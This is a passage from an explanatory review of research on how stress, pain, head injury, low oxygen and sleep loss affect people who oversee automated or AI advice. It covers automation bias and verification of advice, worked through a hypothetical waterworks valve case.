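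The groups differed in how well confidence tracked accuracy. Reyes and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0.5 when confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all and 1 when it does so perfectly. Students with low cortisol responses scored 0.78, those with medium responses 0.73, and those with high responses 0.68. If an overseer were affected in the same way, a supervisor who looked only at accuracy and average confidence would miss it.

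The paper's subtitle, "Stress Impairs Metacognitive Accuracy", overstates what the experiment showed. The students did not take a stress test on the day of the task. The only deliberate stressor was an experimenter who walked in halfway through and told them there was a problem with their responses. Reyes and colleagues argue that being in the laboratory was itself stressful for the strong cortisol responders, whose heart rates varied more during the first half. But these students' confidence may be less informative whether or not they are stressed. With 27 participants, the study justifies a proper test under stress but little more.

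In *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2016) intervened directly with drugs. They randomly gave 83 men either cortisol or a drug that stimulates the noradrenaline system, both drugs, or a placebo. After 45 minutes, the men answered three short questions that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best known, the task is to find the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost €1.10 and the pair €1.20, so the correct answer is five cents.

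Men who had taken cortisol gave fewer correct answers and more of the tempting wrong ones, but they made no more mistakes of other kinds. This suggests that they were accepting the first answer that came to mind, since general confusion should have increased all kinds of mistakes. The noradrenaline drug had no such effect, but it did make people feel more stressed, which cortisol did not. This mismatch between how stressed people felt and how well they reasoned is another reason to be careful about relying on overseers to report their own condition.

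In the valve case, the first answer that comes to mind is to close the valve because the reading is cloudy. Thinking of air bubbles takes a second step, and a fluent explanation that supports the first answer could make people less likely to take it. But none of the men received advice, so the experiment does not show whether stress makes people trust an AI adviser more. It also used only three questions, and a pill does not reproduce everything that happens in an emergency.

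### Choices that stress may leave alone

*Stress and risk* (Rose, 2023) found no significant effect of stress on how much risk people took, contrary to the common assumption that stress makes people reckless. The study was registered in advance and had 194 participants, some of whom went through a group version of the Trier test. All of them chose between pairs of coin-toss lotteries. Rose allowed for careless answers, which can look like a change in taste for risk, and a further analysis gave substantial support to there being no change. The experiment was large for this field, but it was designed to detect effects of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed one as small as the average effect of stress on working memory.

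The second idea is delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Someone who takes €20 today over €40 in a month discounts steeply. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments and found no overall effect, though the margin of error included anything from a moderate effect in one direction to a small one in the other. An earlier meta-analysis reported that stressed people were clearly more impatient, but it mixed experiments on acute stress with questionnaires about difficult lives, so it could not show how acute stress affects choices.

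If these results carry over to overseers, the alarm may do little to change the operator's view of whether a contaminated tank or an empty one is worse. The greater danger would be mispredicting which of the two the valve decision will cause. Forbes and colleagues also mention a recent replication that failed to find more habitual behaviour after stress, which counts against the broader idea that stressed people just fall back on habit.

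### Does stress narrow attention?

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that as people become more aroused, they keep taking in central cues but miss more of the peripheral ones. This is popularly called tunnel vision, but *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) treats it as a narrowing of attention, not eyesight, so an operator could look straight at a maintenance log and still not take it in.

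Evidence supports the idea that stress narrows attention. *Motivation Matters* reports that witnesses to staged crimes tend to remember the weapon well but the criminal's face and clothes badly. Narrowing can also help. Chajut and Algom report in *Selective attention improves under stress* (2003) that people under stress got better at attending to what a task required and ignoring the rest. One of their tests was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself.

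Other results link acute stress to greater distraction. In *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 36 trainees on an advanced firefighting course immediately after a 30-minute search-and-rescue exercise in thick smoke, at temperatures between 60 and 130°C. The trainees pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while ignoring sounds played through headphones. In the first quarter of the task, an unexpected burst of noise slowed them by 41 milliseconds, compared with 23 milliseconds for a comparison group of university staff and students. If stress had narrowed the trainees' attention to the arrows, the noise should have slowed them less than the comparison group.

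By the last quarter of the 20-minute task, the two groups were equally distracted, although the trainees' cortisol was higher at the end than at the start. This fits a short-lived effect on distraction better than one that follows cortisol. But Marsh and colleagues could not randomly assign people to fight fires, and the trainees had also been hot and physically exerted. The groups were equally accurate, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second would hardly matter in a ten-minute decision. The result is useful mainly as evidence against the assumption that stress reliably makes people less distractible.

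Eye movements in the knapsack experiment also suggest that attention may scatter, because people who were stressed and under time pressure looked at more of the items and seemed to spend less time on each. Doroc and colleagues call this tentative, since the finding about shorter looks did not hold up in a fuller analysis. Bad moods may not narrow attention either. *Emotion has no impact on attention in a change detection flicker task* found that people spotted changes at the centre of a picture more easily than changes at the edge, whatever mood the researchers had put them in.

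Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "central". Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, accept that strong emotion tends to narrow attention, but argue that it is hard to predict where attention will go. People who have been assaulted, for example, sometimes remember the wallpaper. Stress does not always increase attention to threats, either. In *Acute Psychological Stress Disrupts Attentional Bias to Threat-Related Stimuli*, stress disrupted the usual tendency to attend to threatening images when they were shown for a tenth of a second, while an earlier study with longer displays had found that stress strengthened it.

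Narrowed attention helps when a person already knows which information matters. In the Stroop task the word is always irrelevant, so ignoring it is always right. A stressed operator could similarly benefit from tuning out radio chatter while taking a water sample. Narrowing becomes dangerous when the crucial fact looks like a side issue. The cloudiness reading is large, red and obviously about the valve, whereas the 2:05 a.m. cleaning is one line in a log. An operator may study the reading carefully and never notice the log entry that gives a reason to doubt it. Davis and colleagues add that attention doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people remember their interpretation of what they saw. The operator may later report having seen cloudy water after seeing only a number on a screen.

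A direct instruction might counteract some of these effects. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under acute stress could still exert deliberate control when told to. Emergency checklists depend on a similar hope, that people can carry out a step when prompted even if they would not have thought of it.

### From a mock interview to a real emergency

Most of these findings come from people who had just given a speech to unfriendly strangers. The speech resembles an emergency more than it may seem to, because it combines a loss of control with the fear of being judged. It also raises cortisol more than the other common method, holding a hand in ice-cold water. Overseers may fear judgement too, if a supervisor is watching or an inquiry is likely. But nobody in the experiments was in danger, and the speech was over before the main task began, whereas an operator has to make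 decisions during the emergency.

Results from mock interviews such as the Trier test may underestimate the effects of a real emergency, such as an explosion or an attack. Shields and colleagues graded stressors on a five-step scale and found that working memory suffered more as severity rose. They placed the Trier test on the fourth step, below ordeals such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war.

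There is also reason to expect stress to do less harm in an emergency than in these experiments. One theory that Shields and colleagues discuss is that stress diverts mental effort towards its cause. People stressed by a humiliating interview would therefore put less effort into an unrelated knapsack puzzle. In an emergency, the decision itself may be the cause of the stress, so the operator may give the valve their full attention. But if the stress comes from the chlorine leak and the valve request is a distraction from it, the request may get less attention.

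The participants differ from overseers as well. Doroc and colleagues recruited healthy people aged 18 to 35, tested them in the afternoon, and excluded anyone who worked night shifts. These choices are sensible for measuring cortisol cleanly, but they leave out experienced operators and people who are already tired. Training might protect the valve operator from some of the alarm's effects, and 20 hours awake might make them worse, but the knapsack experiment can't show whether either is true.

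## How pain, head injury and low oxygen affect judgement

Suppose the valve operator slips on the filter gantry at 3:35 a.m., hits their head and lands on their right wrist. The request to close valve 4 appears five minutes later. The fall is stressful, but it can also impair the operator in ways that stress doesn't. They may be unable to use the hand, see the screen clearly or remember what they have just read. Their condition can also change before the ten minutes are up, so an operator who answers sensibly at 3:41 may be unconscious at 3:48.

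Researchers studying pain, concussion and low oxygen mostly test students, athletes and pilots on memory lists, puzzles and reaction times. No participants in the experiments below judged automated advice, so the implications for overseers and explanation design are inferences.

### Degraded judgement and incapacity

An overseer is incapacitated when they cannot carry out a step of oversight, whereas their judgement is degraded when they can carry out the steps but do some of them badly. Incapacity may affect only one step. For example, an operator with burned hands could notice the valve request, understand it and decide correctly, but be unable to press the control.

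| What the operator loses | What they can no longer do | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Read the request, the log or the hand-held meter | Hearing a spoken request and answering aloud |
| Hearing | Notice an alarm or take a phone call | Reading the screen, once something visible draws them to it |
| Use of the hands | Press the control or take a water sample | Deciding, and telling a colleague what to press |
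| Speech | Ask a colleague by radio to check the tap | Reading, deciding and pressing the control |
| Consciousness | Any of the five steps | Nothing |

An operator who regains access to an explanation may still be unable to verify it. If the operator can't see, the system could read the explanation aloud, and they might understand all of it, but they still couldn't read the meter or the maintenance log. They would have no independent evidence to check the advice or the reasons for it unless a colleague could read out the meter.

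Complete incapacity is fairly easy to detect because no answer arrives, but a confused operator's approval looks like any other. Degraded judgement may also be much more common than complete incapacity after a blow to the head. *Earlier time to aerobic exercise is associated with faster recovery* covers 253 recent concussions, mostly from sport, and only 12 of the injured people (4.7%) had lost consciousness. The group's median age was 17, and half were first assessed four or more days after the injury, so the share could differ for adults who fall at work. Still, a safeguard that reacts only when the overseer stops responding would probably miss most concussions.

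### Concussion and memory

A concussion is a brain injury, caused by a blow or jolt, that temporarily disrupts how the brain works. *The neuropsychological impact of sports-related concussion*, a 2005 meta-analysis, combined 21 studies covering 790 cases of concussion and 2,014 comparison cases. Across all tests and testing times, concussed people did 0.49 standard deviations worse. The losses were much larger in the first 24 hours, at 1.03 for learning new material, 1.00 for recalling it after a delay, and 1.42 for overall cognitive functioning.

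A loss of 1.00 means about 84% of uninjured people would outperform the average concussed person. All three losses are larger than any average loss in the meta-analysis of sleep deprivation. The concussion figures may be somewhat too high for a first injury, because including athletes with earlier head injuries seemed to inflate the effects.

The memory losses could prevent an operator from verifying an explanation even when they understand it. They might read at 3:41 that a technician has just cleaned the sensor, then reach the sampling tap two minutes later and not remember why the sample matters. They could also close the valve and later tell the day shift that it is open. A written record of what they saw, decided and did would protect against the mistaken report, but it would help at the tap only if they could carry it there.

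Some people also have post-traumatic amnesia, a period after the injury when they do not form lasting memories, even though they may be awake and talking. It affected 21 of the 253 people with recent concussions (8.3%). An operator in this state might discuss the valve request fluently and remember none of it an hour later. If a supervisor phoned to ask "Are you all right?", the operator could easily give a convincing answer. Asking the operator what the request was about, a few minutes after discussing it, would be a better test of their memory.

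*Changes in ImPACT Cognitive Subtest Networks Following Sport-Related Concussion* reports that concussion also affects attention, processing speed and the ability to switch between ideas, and that these problems usually improve within two weeks and resolve by four. An operator who seems fine the morning after a concussion may therefore still work through an explanation more slowly than usual.

Symptom reports can reveal effects of concussion that tests miss. In *Scale-free functional brain dynamics during recovery from sport-related concussion*, recently concussed athletes reported far more symptoms than before their injuries, but their scores on cognitive and balance tests did not change significantly. However, *Epidemiology, Pathophysiology, and Treatment Strategies of Concussions* warns that concussed athletes' accounts of their symptoms are not always reliable, and recommends combining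 several kinds of assessment. Athletes may play down symptoms to stay in the game, and an operator alone on a night shift may have similar reasons to play down a headache. As after sleep loss, an operator who reports feeling fine may still be impaired, and a normal test score does not rule that out either.

### Pain and the second task

Pain takes up attention, but experiments suggest that people in pain often maintain their performance on the task they consider most important and do worse on others.

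In *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, Keogh, Moore and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 62 adults to work with or without painful heat on one ankle. In one task, participants cooked a simulated breakfast of five foods that had different cooking times but had to be ready together. Between steps, they switched to another screen to set places at a table. The experimenters told them to prioritise the cooking. Pain had no significant effect on the cooking, but people in pain set an average of 32.6 places, compared with 38.0 in the other group. This result comes from the 52 people who did the task correctly, and Keogh and colleagues call for a replication.

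Whether an overseer checks the log depends largely on which task feels like the main one. If the operator with the injured wrist thinks of the job as answering the request, checking the log may become a secondary task, like setting the table, and they would then answer on time but skip the check. The system might prevent this by making the check part of the answer, for example by asking for the meter reading before it accepts an approval.

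Pain also affected how people remembered their own work. In a second task, participants made words from two sets of letters and could switch between the sets at any time. Those in pain remembered switching 7.5 times on average, and the others 5.4 times. Those in pain did switch more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. An injured operator's later account of how they reached a decision may therefore be less reliable than a log of what they opened and when.

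People in moderate pain can still solve difficult puzzles. In *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning*, Gubler, Zubler and Troche (2024) gave 98 women a standard test of working out the missing piece of a pattern. Everyone did the first half without pain. During the second half, 51 of the women had heat applied to skin treated with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and rated their pain at 4.8 out of 10 on average. Their scores and response times were no worse than those of the pain-free group. Their brain's electrical activity did differ, which Gubler and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had less attention available for the puzzles. If so, they might have done worse than the pain-free group on a harder problem or when interrupted.

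On simpler tests of attention, the average effects of pain are tiny. Gong, Fan and Luo (2019), in *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?*, combined eight studies and found that pain slowed reactions by about nine milliseconds on tasks that required people to stay alert. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two studies, one of which supplied six of the seven comparisons from the same group of about 23 men. Pain had no significant effect on tasks that required people to resolve a conflict or hold back a response, but the margin of error ran from 69 milliseconds faster to 60 milliseconds slower, so this is weak evidence that pain has no effect. Gong and colleagues rated all eight studies as having a high risk of bias.

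Real injuries may have larger effects than heat from a laboratory device, which participants can stop at any time. Morogiello, Murray and colleagues (2018, *The effect of acute pain on executive function*) tested 24 physically active students within 72 hours of a muscle or joint injury and again once the pain had gone. The students took 48.4 seconds in pain and 39.6 seconds without it to draw a line through numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on). They could also repeat longer strings of digits when pain-free. Their scores for repeating digits backwards, which measures working memory, improved too, but not by enough to pass the study's strict threshold for significance.

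Practice could explain much of this improvement, because everyone took the tests in pain first and there was no uninjured comparison group. The students did not get better at learning a list of words, a test that used a new list the second time. Other evidence on working memory is mixed. *Association of Pain During the Evaluation of Delirium* describes an experiment in which people in moderate pain remembered strings of digits less accurately, while Buhle and Wager report that earlier attempts to show that pain disrupts difficult mental work gave inconsistent results.

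Pain may also make people less willing to wait. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, had 107 people make choices about real money with and without strong heat pain on the forearm. When in pain, they chose a smaller, earlier reward over a larger, later one about seven percentage points more often. They also gambled slightly more often when they stood to gain (68% of choices against 63%), but not when they stood to lose. The experiments on acute stress found no such overall changes, which is one reason to consider pain separately from other sources of stress. An operator in pain might prefer to answer now rather than walk to the tap for better evidence, though that choice is quite different from waiting a few days for money.

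### Low oxygen and the failure to notice it

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues, can affect pilots when a cabin loses pressure. In a hypothetical example, an AI system on an aircraft recommends staying at 6,200 metres because it has classified a cabin-pressure warning as a sensor fault. If the cabin really is losing pressure, the pilot has to catch the system's error while hypoxic from that pressure loss.

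Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Multidimensional Cognitive Functions Changes*, combined 59 studies of people at high altitude or in simulated-altitude chambers. Overall, cognitive performance fell by 0.42 standard deviations, and by 0.53 during the first three days. Perception fell most (0.92), followed by long-term memory (0.57), while working memory fell by 0.32. During the first three days, perception fell by 0.43 between 2,500 and 4,000 metres and by 1.12 above 4,000 metres.

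These averages are only a rough guide to a sudden emergency, because nearly half of the individual results came from people who had been at altitude for more than a year. There were also signs that studies with weaker effects had gone unpublished. *Personality-Related Traits and Psychological and Cognitive Outcomes Under High-Altitude Hypoxia* describes a review in which about 65% of laboratory test results got worse at altitude, while 66% of field results showed no change or an improvement. Unlike a pilot in a leaking cabin, people in the field may have had time to adapt.

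Altitude-chamber studies show a clearer pattern. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* reports mixed results between about 2,400 and 4,600 metres, with several abilities unaffected. At higher altitudes, from roughly 3,800 to 7,500 metres, people consistently make more memory errors, hold less in mind and are more easily distracted. The pilot in the example might therefore read the recommendation correctly but forget an earlier pressure reading that contradicts it.

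People can also have difficulty noticing that they are short of oxygen. Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, tested 23 young adults with no formal training in recognising hypoxia, 17 of them active pilots. Participants breathed through a mask twice for 15 minutes, first normal air and then air with 9% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of about 6,200 metres. The experimenters did not tell them which was which, but asked them to report as soon as they believed they were hypoxic.

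Ten of the 23 participants never noticed the low oxygen. Five reported hypoxia while breathing normal air, so some of the 13 correct reports may have been lucky guesses. Asking about confusion would hardly have helped detect hypoxia, since 74% reported some confusion or disorientation after normal air and 83% after low oxygen. Breathing felt increasingly uncomfortable as the low-oxygen session went on, but participants with less oxygen in their blood did not reliably report more discomfort. Pilots in flight might do worse because, unlike the participants, they have not just been asked to watch for hypoxia.

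The same participants showed no measurable loss of accuracy when they named the colours of printed words or mentally rotated shapes. They had already practised both tasks on normal air, which could have hidden a decline. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss a large drop in oxygen, but not that those who missed it made worse decisions.

Training seems to help people recognise hypoxia. Hanakova and colleagues cite military studies in which only a minority of untrained pilots reliably recognised their symptoms, compared with more than 90% after training in some cases. The skill fades, and NATO allows at most five years between sessions. In a survey of 341 military aircrew, *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* found that 46 had experienced hypoxia in flight, and most had recognised it from sensations they remembered from an altitude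 chamber. But the survey couldn't count people who became hypoxic and never realised it.

A fingertip oxygen sensor depends less on the person's judgement. In the mask experiment, it recorded lower oxygen in all 23 participants during the hypoxic session, including the ten who noticed nothing. It can't measure how well someone is thinking, but a low reading could prompt them to put on an oxygen mask before deciding whether to trust the AI system. They may have little time to do this. In aviation medicine, the "time of useful consciousness" is the period in which a person short of oxygen can still act effectively. Hanakova and colleagues stress that published figures are averages and that the time varies considerably between people.

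### Pain relief

Treating an injured overseer's pain might free up attention, but the drugs can also cause impairments. *Paramedic analgesia comparing ketamine and morphine in trauma (PACKMaN)*, a double-blind randomised trial, compared the two drugs in people with severe pain after an injury. Ketamine worked faster but was not better overall. It more often altered patients' behaviour, while morphine more often lowered their blood pressure and oxygen levels. Many patients still had moderate or severe pain when they reached hospital.

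Altered behaviour is a recorded side effect, but it doesn't measure how well someone can judge a recommendation. The pain experiments can't show whether an operator would check the valve request better with an untreated wrist or after a dose of morphine, because Keogh, Gubler, Koppel and Morogiello and their colleagues all excluded people who were taking painkillers. After treatment, reassessing the operator, including their oxygen level, would be safer than assuming that less pain means better judgement.

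## Whether impaired people defer more to automated advice

The evidence is mixed on whether tired, stressed or injured people, who find some kinds of thinking harder, rely more heavily on an AI system's recommendations. In the experiment that tested this most directly, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid slightly more thoroughly than they did during the day, and fewer of them followed it when it was wrong. In another experiment, people who had missed a night's sleep gave more weight to advice, but the advice came from other people and the participants had no way to check it.

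The experiments with automated aids are direct evidence about how tired or stressed people treat automated advice, but only indirect evidence about explanations, because the aids gave a diagnosis, a cue or a suggestion with little or no reasoning. None of the experiments tested injured people.

### The argument from effort

The case for expecting more deference has three premises and a conclusion:

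1. Fatigue, stress or injury makes mental effort more costly.
2. Verifying advice takes mental effort.
3. People cut back on costly effort when they don't expect to lose anything by it.
4. Impaired overseers therefore verify less and let more wrong advice through.

The valve operator could be an example of this. After 20 hours awake, comparing the sensor trace with the maintenance log feels like hard work. The system was right in 190 of last month's 200 requests, so approving this one without reading it will probably do no harm.

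There is good evidence that impairment makes people less willing to exert mental effort, at least when they are tired or stressed. *Sleep deprivation increases the costs of attentional effort* (Massar, Lim and colleagues, 2019) suggests that sleep-deprived people do badly on attention tests partly because they lose the motivation to try. Three nights with only three hours in bed also made 24 healthy adults less willing to put mental effort into earning a reward. In an experiment by Mario Bogdanov and colleagues, described by McGill University, people could choose between a repetitive task and a harder one that made them keep switching. Most preferred the repetitive task, and they preferred it even more when stressed.

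*The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task difficulty* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018) reports the result closest to reading an explanation. It compared 20 students who had stayed awake all night with 19 who had slept at home. The sleepless students rated a reading task as harder, expected it to take longer, and were more likely to skip instructions. An operator in that state might well skip the second half of an explanation, though skipping instructions in a laboratory is not the same as skipping a safety check.

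Some checks take more effort than others. The valve operator's best evidence is two minutes' walk away, which is mostly physical effort, and the adults who had slept three hours a night were as willing as usual to make a physical effort. A tired operator may therefore be more willing to walk to the tap than to work out whether two sensor traces agree, although a laboratory task is weak evidence about crossing a waterworks at night. Someone struggling to stay awake in front of a quiet screen may even find it easier to open a few readings than to sit still.

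The weakest premise for overseers is that they will see nothing to lose. In one experiment, acute stress made people work harder physically to avoid a threat but not to earn money, so an operator who is thinking about contaminated water may keep checking. Tired people don't necessarily use less information, either. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports that people who had missed a night's sleep used as much information as before when choosing between gambles. But when they stood to gain, they relied less on information that helps to find the best option and more on information that helps to find an acceptable one. This suggests that a tired operator might do a simpler check rather than none, such as seeing whether the reading is over the limit without checking whether the sensor works.

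The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people follow wrong advice because they haven't looked at the evidence. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people look at contradictory evidence and decide to trust the aid anyway, while others look at it without taking it in. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully. But counting how often people open the log would not reveal an operator who looks at the cleaning entry without taking it in.

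### The engine-fire checklist

The classic case of automation bias in a crisis comes from aviation. By the early 1990s, accident investigators had cited misuse of checklists in several crashes, and designers were developing electronic versions that could track skipped items. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) warned that these might solve some problems and create others, and the researchers tested pilots in a flight simulator.

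*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when one engine caught fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the other one, 75% followed the advice, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

This is strong evidence that automated advice can mislead trained people in an emergency, but it cannot show whether the emergency made them more deferential, because pilots in both groups had an engine on fire. Testing that would require giving the same wrong checklist to calm pilots as well. The 25% also suggests that some of the pilots who followed the automated checklist would have shut down the wrong engine without it.

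Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow a system without looking at the available evidence, and strong automation bias when they follow it despite having seen contrary evidence. The argument from effort explains only the weak form. Someone who has already read the instruments has made the effort, and defers because they trust the system more than the instruments or themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example of misplaced trust. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people. Its operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats.

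They also argue that an error does not count as automation bias if the operator's workload was unreasonable. This argument could extend to an operator too exhausted to check properly. Urging that operator to trust the system less would not help much, but relieving them might.

### Checking an aid after 20 hours awake

In 2011 the three Berlin researchers who identified the different routes to error published an experiment on sleep loss. In it, 32 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor failed, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for a minute during the repair.

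An automated aid displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. For half the students, it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. As side tasks, they wrote down the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirmed a radio link by clicking an icon as soon as it appeared.

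Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart and in random order. They got up at 8 a.m. on the day before the night session, so they had been awake for at least 20 hours when it began. Every session had five 40-minute blocks, and the students used the aid only in the middle three. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave its only wrong diagnosis. That session was during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

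| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Needed readings opened before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

So the tired students verified more. The day group's behaviour suggests why that helped. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened on average only 61.5% of the readings needed to test it, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on.

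The extra care had drawbacks. At night the students rated the work as more effortful, and they became slower to confirm the radio link as the session continued, though their carbon dioxide records did not get reliably worse. Students whose aid also made repairs found faults as quickly at night as by day. But when the experimenters took the aid away for the last block, these students had much more trouble at night than by day. Students whose aid only gave a diagnosis did not have this problem. A highly automated system might therefore help a tired overseer during a routine night but leave them worse off when it fails.

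### Compensatory control

The Berlin team explained these results with compensatory control, a theory that the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey published in 1997. According to the theory, people who are tired or stressed notice that they are slipping and respond either by trying harder or by lowering their standards on things that matter less. Their performance on the main task can then look normal while the strain shows up in greater effort, simpler methods or neglected side tasks. People in pain who kept a simulated breakfast on schedule but set fewer places at the table behaved much as the theory predicts.

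If impaired people protect their main task and drop secondary ones, an overseer who sees checking as part of the main job should keep doing it, while one who sees it as an optional extra should drop it early. Earlier experiments with sleep-deprived people on a similar control task found that they kept up their fault diagnosis but gathered information in less demanding ways, so the Berlin team thought tired students might check the aid less.

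The researchers offer two explanations for the opposite result. The students may have known that they were prone to mistakes and taken more care, or they may have used the extra checking to keep themselves awake. In a busy control room, an operator who checks out of caution might keep checking when several alarms sound at once, whereas one who checks to stay awake would no longer need to.

The surprising difference in errors depends on a single wrong diagnosis and the eight students who followed it. If sleep loss made no difference, a split as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 4% of the time. If just two more students in the night group had followed the diagnosis, chance could easily have explained the difference. The increase in checking is small but better supported, because it comes from all 32 students and many faults.

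The conditions also favoured checking. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. Checking took a few clicks, and for most of the session there was little else to do. The students were sleepy but not badly impaired on a simple reaction-time test, averaging 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day. The experiment shows that tired people don't inevitably defer more, but not that an exhausted, busy overseer who has had no warning would check as carefully.

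### More checking without more accuracy

In a NASA-funded experiment, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same life-support simulator to separate the effects of time of day from those of lack of sleep (*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*). They trained people around midday and brought them back a few days later for sessions at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. They did not keep anyone awake. Each of the 49 people in the main analysis used the simulator in one session and did a different task in the other.

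The 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than the correct one before it, while the 5 p.m. group checked the two about equally. Up to this point, the results resemble those from Berlin.

But the extra checking didn't lead to better repairs. Across both groups, only 17% of repair orders were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right, and the time of day made no measurable difference. These accuracy figures don't support Clegg and colleagues' claim that the additional engagement helped the 5 a.m. group with diagnosis.

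Training may explain why checking helped in one experiment and not in the other. The Berlin students practised for four hours and then had to pass a 45-minute skills test. The people in the NASA-funded study spent 30 to 40 minutes on a slide presentation and five minutes practising, during which they saw one fault. They may have opened the right readings without knowing what the numbers meant. The valve operator could likewise read the hand-held meter correctly and still close the valve, if nobody had explained that bubbles can make the fixed sensor give a false reading.

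After the wrong diagnosis, the experimenters removed the aid for one more fault. Accuracy rose to 66%, so people did much better with no advice than with bad advice. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had already seen the aid fail and were probably on their guard. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) avoided that problem by using separate groups. Everyone with an aid first saw it work perfectly several times. Then it unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and the other group none. Accuracy fell in both groups, but much further in the group given wrong advice. The group given no advice was mainly slower.

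Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when it is less confident. For the waterworks, "possible cloudiness, cause unknown" would probably be safer than a definite but doubtful diagnosis. Applying this to tired operators is an inference, because the comparison did not involve sleep loss. Such wording also would not prevent omission errors, such as missing the unreported leak at filter 2.

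The other task in the 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. sessions illustrates that danger. People had to keep a moving target centred, listen for radio messages, manage fuel tanks and watch for warning lights, all at once. They did most of this as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m., but they noticed only 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% in the late afternoon. The drop appeared only when the tracking was difficult. An earlier group had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant. Compensatory control would predict this pattern, so an overseer could examine every recommendation carefully at 5 a.m. while missing problems that come without one.

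### Sonar operators over 24 hours

Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task just for the study. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 serving military personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The personnel did a realistic version of the job at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleep or caffeine in between.

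In three of the four sessions, a cueing system drew dashed circles around objects that might be the main target. The operators had to accept or reject each circle, say what kind of object it marked and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The system missed some targets and circled some harmless objects at constant rates, which the researchers kept secret for security reasons. Each operator did one session without cues, either the first morning or that evening, and the researchers treated both the morning and evening sessions that day as a rested baseline.

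| Measure, with cues | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Stated trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

There is no sign here that fatigue made the operators accept more false cues. But their judgement of their own answers got worse. Metacognitive sensitivity, scored from 0.5 to 1 as in the Chilean experiment, fell from 0.75 to 0.70. This was because the operators' average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in real finds stayed at about 3.6.

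This change is modest, but it matters because commanders use the operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. In other kinds of oversight, fatigue could make people worse at deciding when to ask for help without making them less accurate.

The experiment can't show whether the cues kept performance steady, because nobody did the task tired and without them. The cues did not improve detection when the operators were rested. Smith and colleagues think expertise is the more likely explanation for the steady performance. In an earlier study of theirs, similar operators also kept up their performance through a sleepless night without cues.

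Practice could also have hidden a harmful effect of fatigue on how operators used the cues, because everyone became more familiar with the task as they became more tired. Practice may also explain why they finished faster, although some may have hurried because they wanted to go home. Each session contained only five targets of the main type, so an operator's score on them could change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

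The operators' trust fell, but they went on using the system much as before. A supervisor who asked them how far they trusted the cues would have wrongly expected them to reject more by the second morning.

### Advice that people can't check

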